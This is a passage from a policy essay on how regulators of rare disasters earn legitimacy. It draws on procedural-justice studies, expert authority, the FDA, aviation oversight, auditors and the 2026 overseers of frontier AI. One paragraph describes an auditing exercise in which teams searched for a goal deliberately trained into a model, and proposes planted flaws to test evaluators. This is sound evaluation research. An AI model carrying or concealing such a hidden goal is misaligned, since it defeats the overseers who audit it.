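| Getting the preferred decision | 0.258 | 0.416 |
| Referendum instead of council | 0.123 | 0.024 (could be chance) |

Getting the decision they preferred raised people's acceptance by about two and a half points on a seven-point scale. It also made the procedure seem fairer to them, with twice the effect of holding a referendum. This helps explain why surveys find such a strong link between fairness and acceptance.

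Another of their experiments is closer to a regulator's consultation. They gave school classes an average of about $290, which could go to Doctors Without Borders or pay for a class celebration. In some classes experts made the choice, with or without a student discussion first. Discussion raised perceived fairness by 0.166 but acceptance by only 0.015, and the rise in acceptance could be chance. Obvious unfairness had a larger effect on acceptance. When an experimenter sided with the losers of a class vote and forced a second vote, acceptance was 0.135 lower than after a neutral vote.

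In these experiments, "outcome" means whether people got the decision they wanted, which they can see at once even if the safety benefit is invisible. Someone who wanted Diablo Canyon closed would know immediately that the store had its licence. A regulator therefore shouldn't expect an excellent hearing to make the losers accept the decision. In a separate survey experiment and case study, Esaiasson and two co-authors found that listening to people and explaining decisions increased acceptance more than following majority opinion did, but that the losers found it hard to believe politicians had listened. Fair procedures may still build trust over many years, an effect that one-off experiments can't measure.

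Strebel, Kübler and Marcinkowski (2018), in *Why it’s not just about the outcome*, tested a different kind of outcome, a public body's performance. They asked 5,000 people in eight metropolitan areas in France, Germany, Switzerland and Britain to choose between imaginary commissions planning an underground railway. Cutting the budget overrun from 20–30% to 0–10% made people almost 20 percentage points more likely to choose a commission. Electing its members and opening its documents and negotiations to the public also helped, but less.

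People valued these features about equally whether the overrun was large or small, so good performance didn't make them indifferent to procedure. According to the journal version, *The importance of input and output legitimacy in democratic governance*, elections mattered somewhat more when a commission could act without further approval, but openness did not. However, everyone in the experiment knew the size of the overrun, so the results don't show how people judge a regulator whose performance they don't know.

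Surveys on AI regulation are vaguer still. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. A median of 55% did, with national figures ranging from 22% in Greece to 89% in India. Few of those countries had a specialised AI regulator, so the answers probably reflect trust in government more than knowledge of how it regulates.

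### Looking proper

The most serious objection to relying on procedure comes from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan. They argued in 1977 that organisations gain acceptance by adopting the structures society expects of them, such as planning departments and formal evaluations, even if these have little effect on the work. This is especially useful to an organisation whose output is hard to judge. On this view, a regulator of rare disasters has an unusually strong incentive to look proper, and the public has little chance of telling whether it is also effective.

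Black notes that regulators may try to manipulate how people see their legitimacy. In a review of research on procedural justice, MacCoun (2005) warned that the desire for fair procedure leaves people "susceptible to manipulation and exploitation". Abiri calls the problem "legitimacy-washing" and cites a 2021 study in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, which found that legal form alone, without protected rights or independent courts, made policies, even internet censorship, seem more legitimate.

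In a related argument from 1997, Michael Power observed that auditors often check whether an organisation has a system for checking itself, and spend less time on the work that the system is meant to control. Such audits can reassure everyone while providing little information.

Disaster plans are a clear example of display. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke called some of them "fantasy documents", because nobody had the experience needed to write a realistic one. Before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, the oil industry had promised in its plan to get equipment to a spill within about five hours. The barge meant to carry it was out of service, and the equipment took more than twelve hours to arrive. No one had ever cleaned up such a large spill in open water, but the plan looked credible because it resembled plans for small spills, which do work.

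Regulators sometimes approve plans that nobody has read carefully. BP's plan for a spill in the Gulf of Mexico listed walruses among the local wildlife and named a scientist who had died in 2005 as an expert contact. The Minerals Management Service approved it in 2009, the year before Deepwater Horizon exploded.

### Has it ever changed a decision?

A procedure is good evidence about a regulator only if a poor regulator would find it hard to imitate. Suppose 95% of good regulators and 90% of poor ones hold public consultations. An observer who is 50% confident that a regulator is good should then become about 51% confident on learning that it consults. Now suppose 80% of good regulators, but only 20% of poor ones, have ever reversed a major decision because of an outsider's argument. Learning of such a reversal should raise the observer's confidence from 50% to 80%, as much as 77 quiet years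 would in the earlier example. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why asking what a consultation changed is more useful than asking whether one took place.

South Korea's panel passes this test because the government resumed work on two reactors that the president had promised to stop. Diablo Canyon partly passes, because the objection changed the NRC's analysis but not the licence.

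It also matters whose arguments succeed. In a 2006 study, Jason and Susan Yackee examined 40 American rules and about 1,700 public comments on them. They found that agencies tended to change the rules in the direction that business wanted, but found no similar effect for other commenters.

Counting reversals can also mislead, because a careful authority may seldom need to reverse a decision, and a cynical one can put a foolish proposal in a draft so that it can withdraw it later. Reviewers can avoid these problems by starting from mistakes. When inspectors discover that a type of pump is unreliable, for instance, reviewers could search old hearings and comments for earlier warnings about it. If someone gave a warning and got a standard reply, the consultation was probably for show. If plant mechanics knew about the pump but never commented, the procedure failed to reach the right people.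 Ordinary faults are common enough that reviewers can do this without waiting for an accident.

An authority could also test its reviewers by hiding a few errors in a draft safety assessment, with the legislature's knowledge, and counting how many they catch. Airports test their security in a similar way. In 2015, undercover investigators reportedly got banned items past American screeners in 67 out of 70 attempts. An authority could test a disaster plan with an unannounced drill, which could begin with calling the phone numbers listed in the plan.

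### Evidence too dangerous to publish

Regulators can't publish evidence that would help attackers, such as the weak points in a nuclear plant's defences or an AI model's working instructions for making a pathogen. Buchanan and Keohane recommend a very strong presumption of openness that good reasons can override. They think public discussion can correct the problems that openness causes, whereas the public can't respond democratically to decisions it never hears about.

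Supporters of open procedure also accept that openness can make officials perform for an audience. The US Federal Reserve publishes transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after five years. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat found in 2018 that once inexperienced members knew the transcripts would be published, they came better prepared but were also more likely to go along with others. A regulator could therefore keep its discussions private for a while but publish its reasons and votes at once.

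Usually only part of the evidence is dangerous. If a regulator had tested whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, it might divide the material like this:

| | Publish | Restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The level of ability that requires stronger safeguards | Nothing |
| Tests | Who tested the model, for how long and with what access | The detailed questions and answers |
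| Result | Whether the model reached that level, and how sure the testers are | Any instructions that might work |
| Decision | The reasons, the votes and any dissent | Passages that reveal restricted material |

Even the result of a review could help an attacker choose a model, so the regulator might delay publishing it until the developer has improved the safeguards. But that risk doesn't justify hiding the standard or the existence of the review. The undisclosed American process for reviewing frontier models before release therefore starts at a disadvantage in earning acceptance.

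Someone independent must read the restricted material, because officials may mistake information that would embarrass them for information that would be dangerous to release. In 1953 the US Supreme Court let the government withhold an Air Force report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians who had died in it. The justices accepted the government's claim that the report would reveal military secrets without reading the report themselves. A victim's daughter found the declassified report nearly fifty years later. It contained a good deal of information about poor maintenance but little about secret equipment.

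Judges and a small legislative committee can read such documents but may not understand them. Britain's arrangement for some security cases would help. A lawyer with clearance sees the secret evidence and argues for the person who isn't allowed to see it, although the two generally can't discuss the case afterwards. An engineer with clearance could have examined the withheld documents for Mothers for Peace in the same way.

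Governments need to arrange this access in advance. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to omit the methods from papers on making bird flu spread between ferrets. Officials planned to share the full versions with scientists who needed them, but couldn't set up a system quickly enough. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and changed its advice, and the journals published both papers in full.

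### Decisions that can't wait

The Diablo Canyon licence took 27 months, and a frontier AI developer would replace its leading model several times in that period. A regulator can save time by consulting on general rules before it needs them. If the public has already debated how capable a model must be to need stronger safeguards, officials can apply the resulting threshold to a new model in days, publish short reasons and hold a full hearing afterwards.

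A hearing held after the regulator's decision works only if it can still undo that decision. If the regulator wrongly blocks a model, the developer loses some months of revenue, but the hearing can lift the block. If it wrongly approves a model that runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can withdraw the model, although some harm may already have happened. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy them and a hearing can't undo the release. The regulator should therefore be able to block a release of weights immediately and hear objections afterwards, but it should hear objections before approving one.

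## Relying on expertise and independent scrutiny

Most people at a hearing about a reactor can't check the engineers' calculations, so at some point they have to take an expert's word, however open the procedure is. Knowing more about reactors does not obviously give anyone a right to make binding decisions about them. Even if it does, outsiders need a way to tell who knows more.

### Does knowing better give anyone a right to rule?

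The best-known argument that expertise can justify authority comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*. On his "service conception", authority is justified by the service it does for the people who obey it. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) explains three conditions for this. People must act better by following the authority than by relying on their own judgment, which Raz calls the normal justification thesis. Acting well must also matter more than deciding for oneself, which would rule out an authority on whom to marry. Finally, the authority must base its orders on reasons that already apply to the people it commands.

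A nuclear authority seems to qualify easily as legitimate. A plant owner already has reason to avoid exposing the neighbours to radiation, and an inspector who knows more about cracks in steel can help the owner act on that reason. Hardly anyone thinks it valuable to decide for themselves how thick a reactor vessel should be.

Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most people have never consented to a government's authority. Estlund argues that a justification for power must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, including mistaken ones. Even if one religion were true, its priests could not rule atheists on that ground, because atheists can reasonably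 doubt it. Reasonable people can also doubt a regulator's estimate of a risk that nobody has observed.

Estlund thinks knowledge is relevant. His model is the jury trial. A jury's verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because evidence and cross-examination tend to produce correct verdicts, and any reasonable person can see that they do. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), he had already accepted that the question "What makes you boss?" sometimes has a satisfactory answer.

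Raz accepts part of this. Kirby quotes him as writing that an authority's legitimacy "must be knowable to its subjects". Viehoff (2016) adds in *Authority and Expertise* that obeying an expert helps people only if they are better at identifying the expert than at judging the matter themselves.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a town council deciding for itself whether its plant is safe enough would be right 70% of the time. A good authority would be right 90% of the time, and a poor one, which favours the owner, only 40%. The council gains by deferring only if it is more than 60% sure that the authority is good, because 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%. In the earlier example of the two authorities, an observer who began undecided was 54% sure after ten years without an accident, and would need about 23 such years to reach 60%. A council with only the accident record to go on should therefore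 rely on its own judgment for the first two decades, even if the authority is good.

Kirby finds support in Raz's writings for both sides of the question of whether an authority can be legitimate when its subjects have no reliable belief that it is. This is a technical question for most authorities, but a rare-disaster regulator might have no authority in its first twenty years if legitimacy requires such a belief.

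Viehoff observes that someone who can't make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits, and that people who disagree about medicine can compare doctors' success rates. Moral expertise has no such test, because people can check someone else's moral judgments only against their own. Expertise about rare disasters lies somewhere in between, because outsiders can count how often an engineer's pumps fail, but not how often the engineer's reactor would melt down. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, notes that on Raz's view, people need only assess an authority's track record, not understand its reasoning. Assessing the track record is usually easier, but for these regulators it may be harder. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, doubts that people can do this reliably even in ordinary cases, since it is often vague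 whether following an authority has made them act better.

Viehoff separates two claims that are easy to confuse: that people must obey someone because that person is an expert, and that an expert should fill an office whose power has some other source. A country needs a single set of reactor rules, so the law can create an office to make them, and a sensible legislature will want an engineer in it. If the president appoints someone incompetent instead, that person still has the power to make the rules, even if the country's best engineer would make better ones.

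Viehoff doubts that even an expert has a claim to the office, but he thinks legislators may consider expertise when they design it. This seems right for regulators. Expertise is a reason to appoint them, but their authority comes from the law. This view also fits the earlier division of labour, in which politicians choose the acceptable risk and engineers work within it. But politicians still need to be able to tell whether an engineer is good before a disaster happens.

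### Thalidomide and the FDA's reputation

People who can't observe results often rely on reputation. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter examines this in *Reputation and Power* (2010), his history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A former FDA employee reviews the book in Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)*. In Carpenter's account, the agency became powerful by cultivating several audiences, including the public, Congress, drug companies and scientists. These audiences notice different things. A statistician can tell whether the agency demands good trials, while most of the public hears only about the most dramatic cases.

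In *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette that the most vivid of these was thalidomide. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell the sedative, which was already on the market in dozens of countries. According to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, Kelsey, a medical officer at the agency, refused to approve it because the evidence of its safety was inadequate, despite constant pressure from the company. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects.

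The harm thalidomide caused abroad showed what Kelsey had prevented in the United States. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* puts the number of children harmed at about 5,000 in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* gives an estimate of 17 affected births in the United States. Doctors there had handed out samples, and some mothers had obtained the drug overseas.

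These figures allow a rough estimate of the benefit. The United States had about 4.4 times as many births as West Germany. German sales lasted four years, and American sales would have lasted about one before the danger became known. If Americans had used the drug as freely as Germans, it would have harmed about 5,000 × 4.4 / 4 = 5,500 American children. The true figure could be much lower, since Germans could buy the drug without a prescription. A nuclear authority can't make even this crude comparison.

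The thalidomide case is still weaker evidence about the FDA than its fame suggests. Kelsey's reasoning was sound, but she did not know about the birth defects, and an official who refused every drug would have stopped thalidomide too. To distinguish a careful agency from a slow one, people also need to know which good drugs it delayed. Other countries provided evidence of such delays too. Critics in the 1970s complained of a "drug lag" because new medicines often reached European patients first. Asterisk's reviewer says the lag has gone and the FDA has recently reviewed drugs faster than any other agency in the world.

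Politicians also helped to make Kelsey famous. In the summer of 1962 a bill to strengthen the FDA was stuck in Congress. Staff of the Senate subcommittee behind the bill leaked her story to the *Washington Post*, which published it in July. President Kennedy gave her a medal in August, and Congress passed the bill by October. It mainly added a requirement to show that drugs work, although, as *New Rules for New Drugs* points out, nobody had questioned whether thalidomide worked.

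The same article argues that officials learned from her story to expect rewards for caution but none for approving a drug, even a good one. *Drug Kingpin*, a hostile review of Carpenter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly claims that regulators who feel uneasy about a new product tend to delay or block it. A regulator that depends on its reputation may therefore protect that reputation at the public's expense.

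A regulator's reputation can also fall after good work as well as bad. In 2000, 61% of Americans thought the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective. By 2006, after the agency had been slow to act on evidence that the painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks, only 36% did. That fall was at least partly deserved. But one of the sharpest declines in the agency's reputation followed its rapid authorisation of Covid-19 vaccines, which Asterisk's reviewer calls a triumph. A good reputation leads people to see a regulator as legitimate, but it is unreliable evidence that the regulator is competent.

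### What an FDA for AI would need

Several politicians, companies and researchers have proposed an FDA for frontier AI. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine what that would take in *An FDA for AI?* They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test a product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go further. A drug company tests a new molecule on animals, then on a few healthy people, then on patients in larger trials. It submits a large file of results to the FDA, which decides whether the company may sell the drug. The agency can later demand more studies, change the label or withdraw the drug.

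A regulator's power to refuse approval improves drug testing, because companies that want to sell a drug have to test it the way the regulator requires. Companies also earn the most from their newest drugs, so even a profitable company needs the regulator's good opinion for its next application. This incentive should carry over well to AI, because developers depend on a stream of new models.

Other conditions carry over badly:

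- **A fixed product.** A drug stays the same molecule after approval. Developers and customers can alter an AI model or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear when the result needs a new approval. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that some models change almost weekly, and would regulate the company instead of the model.
- **Known harms and large samples.** Toxicologists know that drugs can damage the liver and how to measure the damage. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the rule of three puts the risk below about 1 in 1,000. Analysts have no comparable list of the ways an AI model could cause a catastrophe, and no trial in which a few thousand small catastrophes could safely happen.
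- **Visible testing and sales.** It is hard to sell a new medicine in secret, because doctors prescribe it and insurers pay for it. A developer could train a model without telling anyone, although the computing power needed may give it away.
- **Safe storage.** A failed drug can sit on a shelf, but a thief who copies an unapproved model can run it.

The thalidomide comparison may not carry over to AI either. Americans could learn from West Germany's experience without sharing it because a pill harms only the person who takes it, or her child. If one country blocks an AI model and another allows it, a cyberattack or an engineered disease created with its help could harm both countries, and the regulator that blocked the model would get little credit for having been right.

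Even the FDA does not control everything it is supposed to. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approving frontier AI the way the FDA approves drugs may not exist yet but could develop. The FDA started in 1906 with no power to block a drug. It got that power in 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 people, and drugmakers had to prove effectiveness only from 1962. An AI regulator could similarly begin with mandatory reporting and learn how to test. But the FDA could learn from disasters because the country recovered from them, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that recovery from the worst AI disasters might not be possible.

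### Five kinds of outside scrutiny

If neither results nor reputation can show that a regulator's experts are competent, other experts can check their work. The public has a different role, since its members are better at raising neglected concerns than at finding errors in a calculation. The value of expert checks depends heavily on five practical details.

| | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it may see | What it may publish | Who must respond |
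|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing committee (US reactor safeguards committee) | The NRC's commissioners | The NRC | Applications and the staff's analyses | Its advice, and most of its discussions | By custom, NRC staff |
| Accident investigator (US National Transportation Safety Board) | The president, with the Senate's consent | Congress | Wreckage, records and witnesses, by subpoena if necessary | Its full report and most of the evidence | The transport secretary, within 90 days |
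| Industry peer review (Institute of Nuclear Power Operations) | Reactor owners | Reactor owners | Almost everything at a plant | Very little about any one plant | The plant's owner |
| Foreign peer review (International Atomic Energy Agency) | The agency, at the host country's invitation | Mostly the agency and the host | What the host shows it | Its report, unless the host objects | Nobody |
| Paid auditor | Usually the company | Usually the company | What the contract or the law allows | Often only a conclusion | The company |

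The reactor safeguards committee shows why the right to publish matters. In June 1956 it advised the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, that nobody yet had enough information to be sure a novel reactor planned near Detroit would be safe there. The commission withheld the advice and allowed construction two months later. One commissioner told Congress about the advice, and in 1957 Congress established the committee in law and required it to report publicly on licence applications. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, without injuring anyone.

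The committee still depends on the agency it advises. The NRC's commissioners choose the committee's members. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to cut the committee back to the minimum the law requires, and the agency has since narrowed the committee's role. A legislature could reduce this dependence by letting an outside body, such as a national academy of sciences, choose some of the members.

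In 1974 Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) from the Department of Transportation so that investigators could criticise the department's own regulators. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced four bolts. Nobody died, but the board investigated, and in 2025 it faulted both Boeing and the department's aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

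The board can't make anyone follow its advice. After a fuel tank exploded on a TWA jumbo jet in 1996, killing 230 people, the board urged the FAA to require a way of making the vapour in tanks less flammable. The FAA did so in 2008. In a field with few accidents, an accident investigator should also have the power to examine near misses, because it would otherwise have little to investigate.

American reactor owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after Three Mile Island. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees explains that they were willing to criticise one another because an accident at any plant could ruin them all. The institute's inspectors, many of them on loan from other plants, know where to look for problems, and staff can be frank with them because their reports are confidential. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after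 finding that operators had slept on duty. The institute had criticised the plant for years with little effect. After the shutdown, it told the owner's directors that management had failed, and the company's two top executives soon left.

When plant owners review each other's plants and keep the reports secret, the public cannot learn whether they are strict with each other. A good peer review system may make plants safer without giving outsiders any reason to believe that it does, so it adds little to legitimacy unless the regulator can read the reports and publish the overall findings.

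Foreign reviewers don't share the host country's commercial interests, but they come by invitation and may be lenient in the hope of lenient reviews at home. In 2007 a team from the International Atomic Energy Agency found that Japan's nuclear regulator was effectively independent of the officials who promoted nuclear power, although it suggested making this clearer in law. After the Fukushima accident, Japan's parliamentary commission found collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator. Foreign reviewers would be more useful if the host had to accept regular visits, publish the report and answer each finding by a fixed date.

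### How the 737 MAX got through

The FAA has long let private experts certify aircraft on its behalf. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees were doing this work, while the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50 staff.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the plane was pitching up too steeply. Boeing first designed the software to turn the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees, but later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at low speed. The FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed did not learn of the change in time, and they let Boeing leave the software out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials.

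Boeing had a strong motive to make the change seem minor, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered the software on a Lion Air 737 MAX, and the crash killed 189 people. FAA analysts then estimated that, without a fix, the design could cause about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots but let the planes fly while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. China grounded the MAX the next day, and many other countries did so before the FAA.

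The FAA had the legal right to see everything, but its staff didn't know enough about MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, to ask the right questions. In October 2019, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found that the agency had not been sufficiently aware of MCAS. The NTSB found that Boeing had not adequately considered how pilots would react to several alarms at once. Outside scrutiny worked well in this case, but it came after two crashes had killed 346 people.

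In 2019 the FAA told Congress that ending delegation and doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. Safety had improved for decades under delegation, which works best on familiar parts, where the company and the regulator both know what can go wrong. The MAX case suggests that a regulator should itself review anything new and anything the company would profit from understating. In 2020 Congress moved in this direction by requiring manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and giving the FAA a say over which of their employees may act on its behalf.

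### Who pays the examiner

A company that issues bonds usually pays an agency such as Moody's to rate them. In the years before the financial crisis, a handful of banks brought these agencies most of their work on mortgage securities, and a bank that disliked a rating could go to a rival. The official American inquiry into the crisis reported that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

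The agencies' models were also poor, so those downgrades don't prove that payment by issuers caused the problem. Better evidence comes from the early 1970s, when Moody's charged issuers for rating corporate bonds but Standard & Poor's still charged investors. The economists John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings on average until 1974, when it began charging issuers too and its ratings rose to match Moody's.

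Corporate bond ratings held up much better in the 2008 financial crisis than ratings of mortgage securities, although issuers paid for both. Some companies default every year, so investors can eventually tell if an agency's ratings are too generous. The mortgage securities were new, and their safety depended on house prices not falling nationwide at once. Such a fall had not happened since the 1930s. Conflicts of interest seem to do the most damage when there are few results to check judgments against, as with regulators that guard against rare disasters.

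Safety reviews can have the same conflict. In *The Regulator–Regulatee Relationship in High-Hazard Industry Sectors*, Le Coze and Journé describe how French inspectors can demand a second expert opinion on a hazardous plant's safety case, but the operator chooses the expert and signs the contract.

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment with the regulator that changed the rules for some of the plants. The regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and engineers repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

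The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the method of payment. The repeated measurements may have mattered most, and they are the hardest part to copy when the harm is rare. An engineer can measure a chimney again a week later and catch a false reading, but no second measurement will reveal that an auditor misjudged the risk of a once-in-10,000-years accident. When nobody can check an auditor's conclusion, it matters more that the audited company neither chooses nor pays the auditor.

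### When only the company can run the test

Companies can reply that independence is worth little without competence, and that only their own staff understand the system well enough to test it. This argument is a serious one in the case of frontier AI. Ball lists the main safety tasks, such as making models resist manipulation and monitoring how people use them, and argues that only a developer can take primary responsibility for each. An outside engineer with no access to a model's internal workings may miss what an insider would find.

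Regulators can reduce their ignorance by hiring experts. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners. Banks are not the only source of banking expertise, partly because governments have paid for decades to train people outside them. The 737 MAX shows the danger of leaving such training too late. Rival AI developers also have the necessary skills, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested some of each other's models and published the results. But rivals may share an interest in weak rules, and they have trade secrets to protect.

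A regulator that needs the company's engineers can let them run the tests while deciding for itself what to test and what the results mean. It can choose the scenarios, watch the work, keep the raw records and set the passing score beforehand. It can also question the engineers without their managers present and protect those who disagree with the company's conclusion.

The regulator can even assess testers who are more skilled than its own staff, by checking their answers against a known result. Suppose an outside laboratory plants a dangerous flaw in ten of twenty copies of a model, and the company's testers must find the ten. Guessing would succeed about once in 185,000 attempts, so a correct answer would show skill. In 2025 Anthropic ran a similar test, asking four teams to find a goal that its researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Three teams found it. The fourth, which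 could converse with the model but not see its training data or internal workings, did not.

Such a test can show only that testers find the kinds of flaw someone thought to plant. Carpenter and Ezell warn against assuming that nothing worse can happen than what has already happened, and people who plant flaws can make that mistake too. The regulator should therefore ask several groups to design the flaws, including people who think the company's whole approach to safety is wrong.

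## Applying the tests to the overseers of frontier AI

Britain's AI Security Institute, the oldest public body devoted to frontier AI, started work in November 2023. Three years without a catastrophe provide almost no evidence of how well it works, and the other overseers have even shorter records. Anyone judging them now has to look at where their authority comes from, what they can see and who checks them.

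### The overseers in December 2026

The European Union's AI Office, a department of the European Commission, has the widest legal powers. Under the AI Act of 2024, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A model falls into this group by default if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and tell a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules.

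California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. A company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. If it also earns more than $500 million a year, it must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. As *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains, the idea behind the law is that companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. New York's takes effect in January 2027 and assigns oversight to a new office inside the state's financial regulator.

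The UK AI Security Institute tests models and publishes some of the results. Ministers set it up without legislation, and it can't make a developer hand over a model, change it or delay its release. If a developer refuses access, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public.

The US federal government relies mainly on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A developer should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this. The accord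 creates no legal duties, and Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December the companies agreed on dates. By 31 December each company should have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a published timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

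A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the accord. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers for a study of the risks, including "model control and accountability". It is also building a system through which developers can warn the government early about hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's safeguards) and similar problems. But the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

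### A secret review before release

The United States also reviews some models before release. In June 2026 Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to design a process in which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the White House then decided to keep the process secret.

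The review is officially voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But that same summer the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. Developers deciding whether to volunteer will know about both events and may feel pressure to take part. About 100 organisations have approved access, and nobody has published how the government chose them.

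De Mooy accepts that officials should keep the detailed tests secret. She asks only that a developer, customer or member of Congress be able to find out which models the review covers, how long it can last, who gets access, how to appeal and what the public will learn. Export controls are a good precedent. For decades, the government has published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds above which sellers needed permission to export, while keeping its methods of assessment classified.

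She also wants developers to be allowed to release a model if its review runs out of time, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. This would stop officials from blocking a model by doing nothing. That is reasonable unless the developer intends to publish the model's weights, which nobody can recall once they are out. In that case, officials who miss the deadline should have to explain the delay, but the weights should stay private until they decide.

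Outsiders cannot tell whether the secret review is good or poor. It may be excellent, because the National Security Agency knows a great deal about hacking and its staff may be better than anyone else in government at finding dangerous abilities.

The government had a more open alternative in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department. According to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing its assessments a few days after Trump signed the order. Even before that, the center had no power over developers. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) points out that its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, develops consensus standards and is not a regulator.

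### Proposals for a stronger regulator

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models to the AI body up to 30 days before release, and it would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of offering a model in the United States once the process had proved itself. Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one.

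FINRA has two advantages that an AI body would lack. It oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can anger any one of them and survive, whereas a body with six equal funders would lose a sixth of its budget if one withdrew. It also disciplines hundreds of brokers and firms in a typical year. Outsiders can study those cases to see whether it is strict, but they would have no such record of AI catastrophes.

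The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests protecting the body from its funders by dividing its work. AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but none of their money would go to the people who define what "safe" and "tested" mean. This division is sensible because a biased definition would distort every test that used it. The article also warns that a body with early access to every developer's models would be a prime target for spies, and that allied governments would hesitate to accept an American body funded by industry as the judge of international standards.

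Sunstein prefers a public commission, ideally with five members. It could investigate companies, require regular reports, make binding rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders against catastrophic threats. Companies could challenge its rules and fines in court. He leaves open whether it should license models and whether AI companies should fund it. After the Supreme Court's ruling on removals, Congress probably could not stop a president from firing the commission's members.

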